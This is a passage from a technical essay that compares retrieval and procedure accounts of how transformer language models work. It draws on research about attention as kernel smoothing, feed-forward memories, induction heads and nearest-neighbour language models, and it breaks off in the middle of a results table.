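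He also trained a small network with no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers, using three quarters of all possible pairs and showing every step of the working. It got 96.9 per cent of 1,000 held-out problems exactly right, while GPT-4 managed about 5 per cent at the time. The vocabulary included single tokens for pairs of digits to multiply, such as "3×5", so the network could map each pair to its product. That step is a look-up in a small table, and the full sequence of steps is long multiplication. Both descriptions are correct, as they are for a child who has memorised the times tables. The only way to continue a new worked multiplication correctly is to multiply, so the network is multiplying even if it only continues text like its training examples, as a defender of the retrieval account could say.

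Malach's theorem shows that "it only predicts the next token" describes the format of a model's output and places almost no limit on the computation behind it. It doesn't show what any commercial model computes, because it guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists, and ordinary web text may be nothing like that dataset. Errors also accumulate over long chains. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, a chain of 255 steps, the minimum for eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, is entirely right only about 8 per cent of the time. Malach's proof allows for this by dividing the permitted error by the number of steps, so a 5 per cent failure rate for the whole chain leaves about 0.02 per cent for each step.

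### An exact description that explains little

A description can be exact and still leave almost everything unexplained. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows that for any single prompt one can write a model's output vector y as

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

where the x's are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and each J is a matrix of fixed numbers. In tests on several families of models, the error was about one part in a million at 32-bit precision and one part in a thousand at 16-bit precision.

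Golden gets this result by freezing the non-linear parts of the model at the values they take for that prompt. For example, some models use the Swish function in their feed-forward layers. Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a factor between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor at 0.88 turns the function into the line 0.88x, which still gives 1.76 at x = 2. But at x = 1 the line gives 0.88 instead of the true value of 0.73, and at x = −2 it gives −1.76 instead of −0.24. Golden also freezes the attention weights and the normalisation steps. With all of these frozen, the whole network reduces to one matrix per token. In a small Llama model, each matrix contains more than nine million numbers.

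For any single prompt, a language model is a linear map, but that map holds only for that exact input and fails even for nearby ones. Each new prompt needs new matrices, and getting them requires running the model. The existence of such a map is also trivial. For any non-zero vector x and any vector y, the matrix y·xᵀ/(xᵀx) turns x into y, so one could describe a weather simulation the same way.

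Golden presents his maps as a tool for interpreting models, and they are informative for that purpose because they come from the model's own computation. When one Llama model continued the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most", the main directions in the matrices corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to possible next tokens, such as "most" and "one". This helps explain one prediction but doesn't show what kind of system made it. Describing the model as "similarity search" would be just as uninformative if that description failed the no-borrowing test.

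### What "plausible" means after training for reward

The other half of the retrieval account, plausible continuation, fits a pretrained model well, because "plausible" can mean probable given the training text. Williamson notes that such a model is likely to produce insults, lies and gibberish about as often as they appear in its training text.

After post-training, what "plausible" means depends on which answers were rewarded. When a second model scores answers by predicting how people would rank them, Millière and Buckner describe the results as preferred from a human perspective as well as statistically likely. Such answers can still loosely be called plausible, since a rater who cannot check an answer may favor one that merely looks right.

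The token-continuation description works much less well when a program checks the answers during training. Suppose a pretrained model attempts a hard problem 100 times and produces two correct solutions and 98 plausible but wrong ones. The checker rewards only the two correct solutions, and after enough training most attempts are correct. The model now usually writes the kind of solution that the pretrained model rarely produced. Hinton compares this kind of learning to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It did not need to copy experts' moves, so nobody would describe its moves as plausible continuations of human games. He expects the same approach to work in mathematics and thinks language models are already doing some of it.

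Defenders of the retrieval account can reply that the two correct solutions were already within the pretrained model's range, so the reward may only have changed how often they appear. Sutskever said something similar in 2023, when he told Huang that the second stage of training does not teach new knowledge but communicates what people want the model to be. But companies had not yet trained models at length on problems with automatic checkers, and repeated selection can lead to solutions that the original model would almost never have produced. In either case, similarity to existing text no longer explains why the model produces the correct solution rather than another.

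### Where the positions expect different evidence

On the two-level view, which draws on Millière and Buckner's argument, a model can carry out procedures using steps that are themselves look-ups or similarity searches.

| Point in dispute | Retrieval account | Procedure account | Two-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search inside the transformer | Search does most of the work and brings back continuations of similar text | Search mainly moves information between steps of a computation | Search is common, and chains of searches carry out procedures |
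| Nearest-neighbour systems that do not borrow from a model | They come close to the model's next-token distribution | They fall behind, most of all where the answer takes working out | They fall behind until they borrow the model's own measure of similarity |
| Word counts | They match most predictions, and more text closes the gap | They match routine tokens only | They match routine tokens, and the rest need a chain of steps |
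| Influence of the training text | Each answer depends on a few similar passages | Abilities survive the removal of any particular passage | Facts depend on particular passages, and methods on many |
| Intermediate results | The model has none, or they make no difference to the answer | The model computes them, and changing one changes the answer to match | As in the procedure account, though each step may be a look-up |
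| Unfamiliar problems | Accuracy falls as problems look less like the training text | Accuracy holds wherever the method applies | Accuracy holds while familiar steps suffice and the chain stays reliable |

The two-level view makes the fewest predictions that could prove false, because it agrees with the procedure account on most findings and differs mainly in how it describes them. Its supporters could explain away any result by calling every success a procedure and every failure an unreliable step, much as Marcus could redraw the boundary of the training distribution. To avoid that, they need to say in advance which steps a model uses on a given task and what should happen when someone interferes with one.

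The model's intermediate results distinguish the retrieval account from the other two most clearly. If changing a carried digit inside the model changes the final sum as arithmetic predicts, a search for similar text explains the answer poorly. Finding similarity search inside a transformer would distinguish the three accounts least, because all of them predict some. The details of what the search compares and what it retrieves would matter more.

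## Where similarity search takes place inside a transformer

A transformer compares vectors in every attention layer, in every feed-forward layer and at the output. The formulas for these comparisons are close enough to similarity search to justify the name. They don't by themselves establish the retrieval account, which also holds that the model searches for similar text and returns a continuation of it.

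### The output layer

The matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the hidden state, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, write the probability of token y after text h as

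P(y | h) ∝ exp(⟨φ(h), ψ(y)⟩)

where φ(h) is the final hidden state and ψ(y) is the token's vector. They note that essentially all modern language models have this form. An inner product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle between them, so a token scores well when its vector points the same way as the hidden state.

The last step is therefore a nearest-neighbour search, but the stored items are single tokens. After "The capital of Germany is", the hidden state matches the vector for "Berlin" best because the earlier layers have already computed the answer and pointed the hidden state in that direction.

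The formula also guarantees that two prompts with nearly the same final hidden state get nearly the same next-token distribution, a property that Dalal and Misra rely on. Golowich and colleagues found that such prompts need not resemble each other as text. They built a large table in which each row holds one prompt's logits for many possible continuations, and showed that a weighted sum of other rows closely approximates any given row. They then used this to generate a continuation of a target prompt by running OLMo-1b, a small open model, only on unrelated or nonsensical prompts and combining its outputs. Over a short continuation, the total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's real distribution was 4.95, compared with 6.55 for an earlier checkpoint of the same model and 17.56 for a baseline with only five tokens of history.

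The combined outputs on nonsense came closer to the model's real predictions than an earlier checkpoint of the same model did, which is hard to explain if predictions come from similar passages. But the method takes every number from the model, so it fails the no-borrowing test and cannot serve as a rival description.

### Attention as a weighted average

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side and have their own learned matrices for making queries, keys and values. For a query q, a head computes

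output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

and d is the number of entries in a query or key. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, point out that this is a kernel smoother. Statisticians have used kernel smoothers since 1964, when Nadaraya and Watson each published the method, as *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) recalls. To estimate the price of a house, for example, one can average the prices of other houses and give the most similar ones the most weight. The kernel is the function that scores similarity, and in attention it is exp(q·k/√d).

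Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the prompt supplies three keys, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Their inner products with the query are 1, 0.8 and 0. Let their values be the single numbers 10, 20 and 60, and multiply the scores by a factor β before applying the softmax:

| β | Weight on key 1 | Weight on key 2 | Weight on key 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.374 | 0.168 | 22.2 |
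| 5 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 10.2 |

At β = 0, similarity has no effect and the head returns the plain average of the values. As β grows, the output approaches 10, the value attached to the nearest key, and attention becomes nearest-neighbour look-up. The standard formula sets β to 1/√d, but training can still bring a head arbitrarily close to nearest-neighbour look-up by learning matrices that produce longer queries and keys.

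Mathematicians usually require a kernel to be symmetric, so that a is as similar to b as b is to a. Attention is not symmetric, because queries and keys go through different matrices. Tsai and colleagues note this and found that symmetric versions did about as well at translation and word prediction. The asymmetry therefore matters less for the comparison with kernel smoothing than the fact that the matrices are learned. A statistician picks a kernel before smoothing the data, whereas a transformer learns a separate kernel for each head.

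Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, reach the same formula from research on memory. A Hopfield network, which dates from 1982, stores a set of patterns and recovers one of them when given a damaged or partial copy. In their version, the stored patterns are the columns of a matrix X, and the network updates its current state ξ by the rule

ξ(new) = X · softmax(β Xᵀξ)

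With β = 1/√d and learned matrices for the queries, keys and values, one update is one pass through attention. "Hopfield Networks is All You Need" proves that a single update nearly always recovers a pattern that is well separated from the rest, with an error that shrinks exponentially as β times the separation grows. In the example above, the separation is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so at β = 20 the second key gets e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent, of the first key's weight.

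Attention matches Hopfield retrieval exactly only in a special case. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) specifies a single head whose projection matrices leave their input unchanged, and *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats attention as a limiting case of a wider family of Hopfield networks. A Hopfield memory also returns what it stored, while an attention head passes its result through a value matrix, so its output may be quite different from what it matched.

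When the patterns are not well separated, the update settles on an average of several or all of them. Ramsauer and colleagues report that heads in the first layers of a transformer mostly average over all the patterns and that heads in higher layers average over subsets. So the equation permits the retrieval of single items, but much of what they saw was closer to averaging. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) works out the assumptions under which attention gives the best possible estimate of a hidden quantity, as measured by squared error. Chedid stresses that even then the result may not contain enough information to predict the next token, and that a later stage still has to use the information correctly.

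### Feed-forward layers as memories

Attention accounts for about a third of a typical transformer's weights, and feed-forward layers for the other two thirds. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the hidden state, and K and V are learned matrices. Each row of K is a key and the matching row of V is its value. The function f, often ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer thus scores the hidden state against every key, discards the negative scores and adds up the values in proportion to what remains. Attention does almost the same, except that its weights sum to one and its keys come from the prompt, while these keys are part of the model.

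Geva and colleagues tested which text activates the keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the texts. In the lower layers the texts often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often shared a subject, such as television programmes, without any obvious overlap in wording.

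The researchers then tested whether the values hold continuations. They converted each value into a distribution over the vocabulary and compared its top token with the token that followed the key's strongest trigger text. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, thousands of times the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. Of the 100 most confident values, 46 had a top token that followed at least one of their key's top 50 trigger texts. For example, one value's top token was "part", which was the next word in 92 per cent of its key's top texts, as in "owing in large part".

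These entries fit the retrieval account better than anything else found inside a transformer. The key matches a kind of passage, and the value supplies what usually comes next. But such entries are rare, and a single entry seldom determines the prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of all the entries in a layer, which amounts to hundreds. In every layer, the top prediction of the combined output differed from that of every individual entry in at least 68 per cent of cases.

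Adding the entries' scores can produce a prediction that no single entry makes. Suppose one entry gives Paris, Berlin and Rome the scores 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3. The totals are 3, 4 and 3, so the layer predicts Berlin, although neither entry ranks it first. In the cases where at least one entry agreed with the layer, 60 per cent of the predictions were very common words such as "the" or "of", and 43 per cent of the inputs were shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual entries may "cache" very common patterns. That fits the retrieval account for routine text, with harder predictions coming from combinations of entries.

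The word "memory" also suggests less computation than the formula allows. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the full version, in which each key also has a bias, a fixed number added to its score, and describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer. Two such entries are enough for exclusive-or, the function that Malach's linear predictor could not compute in one step. Let both keys be (1, 1), with biases 0 and −1 and values 1 and −2. For input bits x₁ and x₂ the output is

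ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 − 2 = 0 for (1, 1). One can call this a memory with two entries, but neither entry contains the answer to any particular question. The same formula can describe both a table of stored continuations and a small logic circuit, so one has to examine the learned numbers to tell which a given layer resembles.

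### Induction heads

The best-understood search in a transformer is over the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, study attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. In the small models where the mechanism is clearest, it takes two heads in different layers:

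1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The hidden state at "Dursley" now records that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, makes a query from the current token, "Mrs". Its keys draw on what the earlier head wrote, so the best match is the position that came after "Mrs" last time, which is "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position to the output and raises its logit.

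GPT-2 seems to have a second version, in which the earlier head looks up the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head moves one place forward from there.

Olsson and colleagues say that induction heads carry out a kind of "in-context nearest neighbor" algorithm, and it makes the mistakes one would expect. They tracked a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* during training. After induction heads formed, the model got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because both earlier cases of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

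An induction head's weights hold a learned rule for using the current text, but the head does not look up anything from the training text. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens that nobody has written before. The rule works for any two tokens. In their words, the heads "are *not* memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics".

Several kinds of evidence suggest that induction heads matter. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, since a model that uses its context well should predict later tokens better. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, the same period in which induction heads appeared. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives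 the right token about 1.5 times as much probability, on average, at the 500th position as at the 50th. One-layer models never formed induction heads or showed the jump.

That could be a coincidence of timing, so they also changed the architecture to let each key mix in some of the key from the previous position, which removes the need for the earlier head. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it sooner. They also removed heads one at a time from trained models (ablation). In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They had no ablations for their largest models and rate their evidence there as correlational.

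Later ablations support a causal role for induction heads in some larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on artificial sequences when the experimenters silenced all induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights also got much worse but stayed above chance. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing the 1 per cent of heads that most strongly match earlier patterns lowered accuracy by up to 18.3 per cent on word-sequence tasks that the intact model solved almost perfectly.

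They are only part of the mechanism, however. People also use "in-context learning" for few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new case. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used 19 language tasks to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a vector that represents the task the examples have in common. When they removed heads of one kind, they spared any that also ranked in the top 2 per cent for the other. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms this in three further models, and also confirms that removing induction heads reduces the improvement in loss over a long text more than removing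 function-vector heads does.

The answer therefore depends on the measure. Finding an earlier match and copying what followed explains much of why later tokens are easier to predict, while inferring a task from examples relies more on heads that represent the task. The two mechanisms may be related. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that perform induction on abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and suggests that their output can be viewed as function vectors. If that is right, the search is over roles such as "the same item as the first", which "finding similar text" describes poorly.

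### A proof about nearest neighbours in the prompt

Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, prove that training can produce a literal nearest-neighbour classifier. The prompt contains N example vectors, each labelled +1 or −1, followed by an unlabelled vector. The correct answer is the majority label among the K examples closest to the unlabelled vector. Earlier work had shown that a one-layer transformer can learn the case K = 1, where it is enough for an attention head to put nearly all its weight on the nearest example.

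For K = 3, 5 and other odd numbers up to N − 2, they prove that no one-layer transformer of the kind they study gets every case right in a single pass. In one round of attention, each example pulls the answer towards its own label, with a strength that depends only on that example and the query. When K = 3, for instance, one example might be fairly close to the query and two slightly farther away. If these are the three nearest, the two farther examples must together be able to outvote the closer one. But if two other examples with opposite labels move closer to the query than all three, the first example becomes the third nearest and casts the deciding vote. It must then outweigh the two farther examples combined, because they are no longer among the three nearest. None of the original three has moved, so their strengths are unchanged and cannot meet both requirements.

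The transformer succeeds if it can take K steps and add the result of each one to its input. At every step it attends to the nearest example that it has not used yet, adds that example's label to a running total and marks the example as used. Two learned numbers control this: α rewards similarity, and β, which is negative, penalises used examples. In the limit where α grows very large and β/α approaches −2, the scores divided by α are just the inner products, minus 2 for any example already used. Here is a case with K = 3:

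| Example | Label | Score at step 1 | Score at step 2 | Score at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| B | −1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| C | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | +1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Running total after the step | | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The transformer picks A, then B, then C, and answers −1. The single nearest example would have given +1.

Wu and Cao also prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds this solution from weights that start at zero. Training only has to teach the first step, and the same rule then works for the rest. The assumptions are strong:

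- The vectors are uniformly random points on a sphere, and the labels are symmetric and uncorrelated with one another.
- The value matrix is fixed in advance at a suitable setting, and one matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices.
- There is a single layer with no feed-forward part.
- Training uses the exact average loss over all possible data, which no real training run can compute.

In experiments with 20 examples of 10 dimensions each, Wu and Cao trained transformers on samples, starting from random weights. Accuracy for K = 1, 3 and 5 approached 100 per cent on well-separated test cases, while transformers trained to answer in a single pass did substantially worse. Wu and Cao also report that this works without fixing the value matrix. However, the steps that the transformer adds to its input are vectors, not words, so the proof does not describe the written chain of thought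 of a commercial model. Wu and Cao warn that their simplifications limit how far the results apply to large transformers.

The result supports both sides of the dispute about retrieval. The transformer does exactly what the retrieval account describes, with the prompt as its store. But it has no information about the examples beforehand, and the labels used in training can be random. It has learned an algorithm with a loop, a running total and a record of what it has already used. This is a very clear example of a learned procedure, which supports the procedure account.

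### What the searches do not show

Attention searches the prompt, while the feed-forward and output layers search vectors in the weights, so none of these searches goes through stored documents. Geva and colleagues' model had 65,536 feed-forward keys and a training text of more than 100 million tokens. That is over 1,500 tokens for each key, so a key could not stand for one passage. A model could still spread memorised passages over many entries. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that one can rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a function of its training data. Training examples therefore remain present in a mathematical sense, but this does not establish how much of the text survives in practice.

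Learned layers also determine what counts as similar. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that worked across languages. Given a sentence in English and then in French, it attended to the English word whose translation came next, even where the word order differed. They tested another head on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. For "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal but has no word in common with it, and gave little attention to "gray bird", which shares the word "bird". Across similar problems, about 65 per cent of its attention went to lines of the right type, compared with the 25 per cent expected if it were spread evenly over four equally common types.

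The head could choose "April fish" only if something had already classified January as a month and a bird as an animal. A search engine that matched words would have chosen "gray bird" instead. Olsson and colleagues think that earlier layers may supply representations of these categories, though they could not trace the mechanism in a model of that size. Describing the head as finding the most similar line leaves out this classification and so fails the no-borrowing test.

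Chaining searches also produces results that a single search cannot, and the induction head is the simplest case. In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at "Dursley" carries no information about the word before it, so no query can find "the word that followed Mrs". *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) followed the two stages through training in a small model. The first-layer heads contributed directly to the output at first but stopped doing so once the induction heads had formed, as one would expect if the first-layer heads then served only to prepare the second search.

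Longer chains can answer questions that no single passage answers. Suppose a prompt says that Ann's manager is Bob and that Bob works in Leeds, then asks where Ann's manager works. One search can find Bob, and a second search that uses Bob as its query can find Leeds, even though no sentence mentions both Ann and Leeds. Both steps are look-ups, but the second query depends on the result of the first search, and on the two-level view such a chain is a procedure.

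Geva and colleagues found that the values in lower layers bore almost no relation to the output vocabulary. If a model only looked up values and added them together, they argue, one would expect all its layers to represent tokens in the same way. This suggests that something besides look-ups and addition transforms the representation between the lower and upper layers. They thought the interplay between attention and the feed-forward layers might be responsible, but left the question open.

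## How nearest-neighbour language models compare with ordinary ones

Nearest-neighbour language models search stored text every time they produce a token, while ordinary models don't. Comparing them shows how much a search for similar contexts can explain. If an ordinary model's output already matched the result of searching its training text, adding that search should not change the output.

### How a kNN-LM works

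The best-known system of this kind is the k-nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*. This is the system that mixes a trained model's own distribution with one from the nearest stored contexts, which get a weight of λ. Its store, the datastore, pairs the hidden state for each context (the key) with the token that came next (the value). For a new context x, the program finds the k keys closest to the model's hidden state f(x), with k = 1,024 in the original experiments. Each neighbour votes for its own value, and closer neighbours count for more:

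p(y | neighbours) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))), summed over the neighbours i whose value is y

Here kᵢ is a neighbour's key and d is the squared distance between the two vectors.

Suppose a sentence about a singer ends with "Bizet's", and the search returns four neighbours. The distances here are invented:

| Stored context | Next token | d | exp(−d) | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a new production of Bizet's | Carmen | 1 | 0.368 | 0.53 |
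| the London premiere of Bizet's | Carmen | 2 | 0.135 | 0.20 |
| a piano piece based on Bizet's | opera | 2 | 0.135 | 0.20 |
| a revival of Verdi's | Aida | 3 | 0.050 | 0.07 |

The neighbours give "Carmen" a probability of 0.73. If the model alone gives it 0.17 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.73 + 0.75 × 0.17 = 0.31. A token with zero probability from the neighbours keeps three quarters of the probability the model gave it. In a real passage of this kind, Khandelwal and colleagues report 0.62 for "Carmen" from the neighbours and 0.17 from the model.

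### What searching the training text adds

Khandelwal and colleagues first built the datastore from their model's training text, the 103 million tokens of Wikipedia in WikiText-103. Searching it lowered perplexity on held-out text from 18.65 to 16.12, which means the correct token got about 16 per cent more probability on average. On a collection of books, perplexity fell from 11.89 to 10.89.

The search changed the output even though it drew only on text the model had already trained on, which counts against the functional reading. One test passage, about Anzac Day, closely matched the wording of a passage in the training text. The neighbours gave the next word, "honour", a probability of 0.995. The model gave it only 0.025 despite having trained on the matching passage, so it was not behaving as the retrieval account describes, even where a near-copy existed.

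Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether a model that had memorised its training text could replace the search. They trained another copy of the model until it predicted every token of that text perfectly, then mixed its predictions with those of the original. Perplexity improved by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 from the search on the same validation text, so perfect memory in the weights was no substitute for the search. They suggest that memorising everything makes the model worse at representing which contexts are alike. The experiment comes close to testing a possible defence of the similarity-search explanation, which is that the model runs the same search over a blurred memory of its training text and the datastore restores the detail.

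Another of their experiments is more favourable to retrieval. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and one of the same size trained on about 3 billion tokens had a perplexity of 15.17. When they gave the first model a datastore made from the 3 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.73. Searching the text therefore worked better than training on it for a model with 247 million weights, though a larger model might have learned more from the same text.

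The gain depends partly on near-copies like the Anzac Day passage. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, removed from the datastore every run of eight or more words that also appeared in the test text, along with the text around it. Perplexity with the search then rose from 16.12 to 18.05 on WikiText-103, which erased about three quarters of the improvement. On a collection of books with less repetition, most of the improvement remained, with perplexity at 50.95 without the search, 43.93 with it and 44.97 after the removal. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) studies RETRO, which searches a database of text chunks, and likewise concludes that retrieval helps mainly at the level of surface wording.

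### Taking the search apart

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found that the search had infinite perplexity without the ordinary model's distribution mixed in. If the correct token is not among the values of the 1,024 neighbours, it gets a probability of zero, and one such miss makes the total loss infinite. The infinite figure exaggerates the problem, since giving every token a tiny minimum probability would make the perplexity finite, but something other than the neighbours would then have to predict the tokens they miss.

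They also calculated the best possible mixture, which for each token uses whichever of the two distributions gave the correct token a higher probability. This ideal mixture had a perplexity of 14.23, compared with 19.17 for the normal mixture and 21.75 for the model alone. The model and the search therefore often do well on different tokens, which would be impossible if their distributions matched.

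Xu and colleagues recovered about 55 per cent of the gain without a search. They replaced the datastore with a learned matrix containing one vector for each token in the vocabulary, about 5,000 times fewer vectors than the datastore had. They trained the matrix to predict the next token from the same hidden state that the search used, then mixed its predictions with those of the language model.

They attribute this to using a second representation of the context. The model normally predicts from the output of its last feed-forward layer, while the keys come from just before that layer. Combining predictions from the two points helps even without stored text. They also found that an exact search for the nearest neighbours gave slightly worse predictions than an approximate search that misses some of them (19.74 against 19.17). They suggest that the approximate search's errors prevent overfitting.

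Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, showed that an ordinary model's last layer can closely match the distributions that a kNN-LM produces, so a limit on what that layer can express does not explain the rest of the gain. For each context, they searched for a hidden state from which the unchanged last layer would produce the kNN-LM's distribution, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence was below 0.1. The model's earlier layers do not produce the hidden states needed for these better predictions.

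They also found a case where the search generalises better than the model. They invented 500 villagers and trained models on sentences such as "[villager], who [description], is the parent of [child]", where the description was irrelevant. They then tested the models on the same sentences without the description. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, gave the right names far less probability than a perfect model would, and adding the search helped. Mistral-7B, with about 7 billion weights, showed a similar pattern. A good similarity search should still match the sentences when the description is missing, so these ordinary models behaved less like one than the retrieval account suggests.

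Chiang and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the next token from the stored hidden states and used it in place of the search:

| Test text | Model alone | With the search | With the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 19.66 | 17.69 | 10.76 |
| WikiText-103 | 20.13 | 16.92 | 18.68 |

The network did better than the search on the villagers but captured less than half of the search's gain on Wikipedia. Neighbours therefore contribute something that neither this network nor Xu and colleagues' matrix reproduces. Chiang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

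The search adds less to larger models. Xu and colleagues report these perplexities on WikiText-103:

| Model | Weights | Alone | With the search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 18.25 | 14.84 | 19% |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 14.84 | 12.55 | 15% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 11.55 | 10.37 | 10% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.56 | 9.76 | 8% |

Both accounts can explain this trend. Larger models may hold more of their training text in their weights, which would leave less for the search to add, or they may have better ways to work out the next token.

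### Which predictions improve

Nearest-neighbour search can lower a model's perplexity while making most of its predictions worse. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) found in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* that the search raised the probability of the correct token in only 42 per cent of cases and lowered it in the rest.

The average still improves because mixing limits how much the neighbours can raise the loss. With λ at 0.25, the correct token always keeps at least three quarters of the probability the model gave it, so a complete miss adds at most 0.29 to the loss. A hit can lower the loss by much more. In a passage about a rugby tour, the neighbours gave the correct word a probability of 0.998 and the model gave it 0.124. The mixture gave it 0.34, which lowered the loss by 1.02, enough to offset three complete misses.

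These occasional large gains did little to improve longer passages. Wang and colleagues asked three professional English teachers and editors to compare continuations by GPT-2 small with and without the search. The raters preferred plain GPT-2 51 per cent of the time and the kNN-LM 49 per cent, though each judged only 45 pairs and they often disagreed. As the generated text grew longer, the probability distribution from the retrieved neighbours became more spread out and moved further from the model's. Wang and colleagues suspect that generated text drifts away from the contexts in the datastore, so the search finds poorer matches.

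Researchers also disagree about whether the search helps with rare words. Khandelwal and colleagues thought it helped most with names, facts and other rare patterns, and gave examples. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues tested this across a whole test set with GPT-2 XL in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025). On average, the neighbours gave the correct token less probability than the model did when that token occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore. The difference was largest for tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences, and the affected words included "FreeBSD" and "intoxicated".

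Most rare tokens did not appear among the retrieved neighbours. Their stored contexts were more scattered than those of common words and were often mixed with the contexts of other words. The ordinary model predicted rare words better than an actual search did, even though these are the words for which one would most expect a model to rely on a particular stored passage. Search still helps with some rare facts, as the "Carmen" passage shows, but such examples are not typical.

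### Retrieval and reasoning tasks

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts all kinds of tokens, including many that need no reasoning. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, therefore tested kNN-LMs on 22 sets of tasks. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. One datastore, Wiki, held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each datastore lowered perplexity on text similar to its contents. For instance, Wiki lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.70 to 9.32.

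Geng and colleagues expected pattern matching to be enough for some tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Others required the model to combine facts or calculate. These are some of the scores for Llama-3-8B:

| Task | Alone | With Wiki | With textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews: positive or negative | 79.10 | 80.45 | 79.40 |
| CommitmentBank: does one sentence follow from another | 64.29 | 71.43 | 66.07 |
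| RTE: the same kind of question | 70.76 | 61.37 | 70.76 |
| HotpotQA: questions that need two or more facts | 25.14 | 24.48 | 24.63 |
| ARC-Challenge: school science questions | 44.88 | 43.94 | 43.26 |
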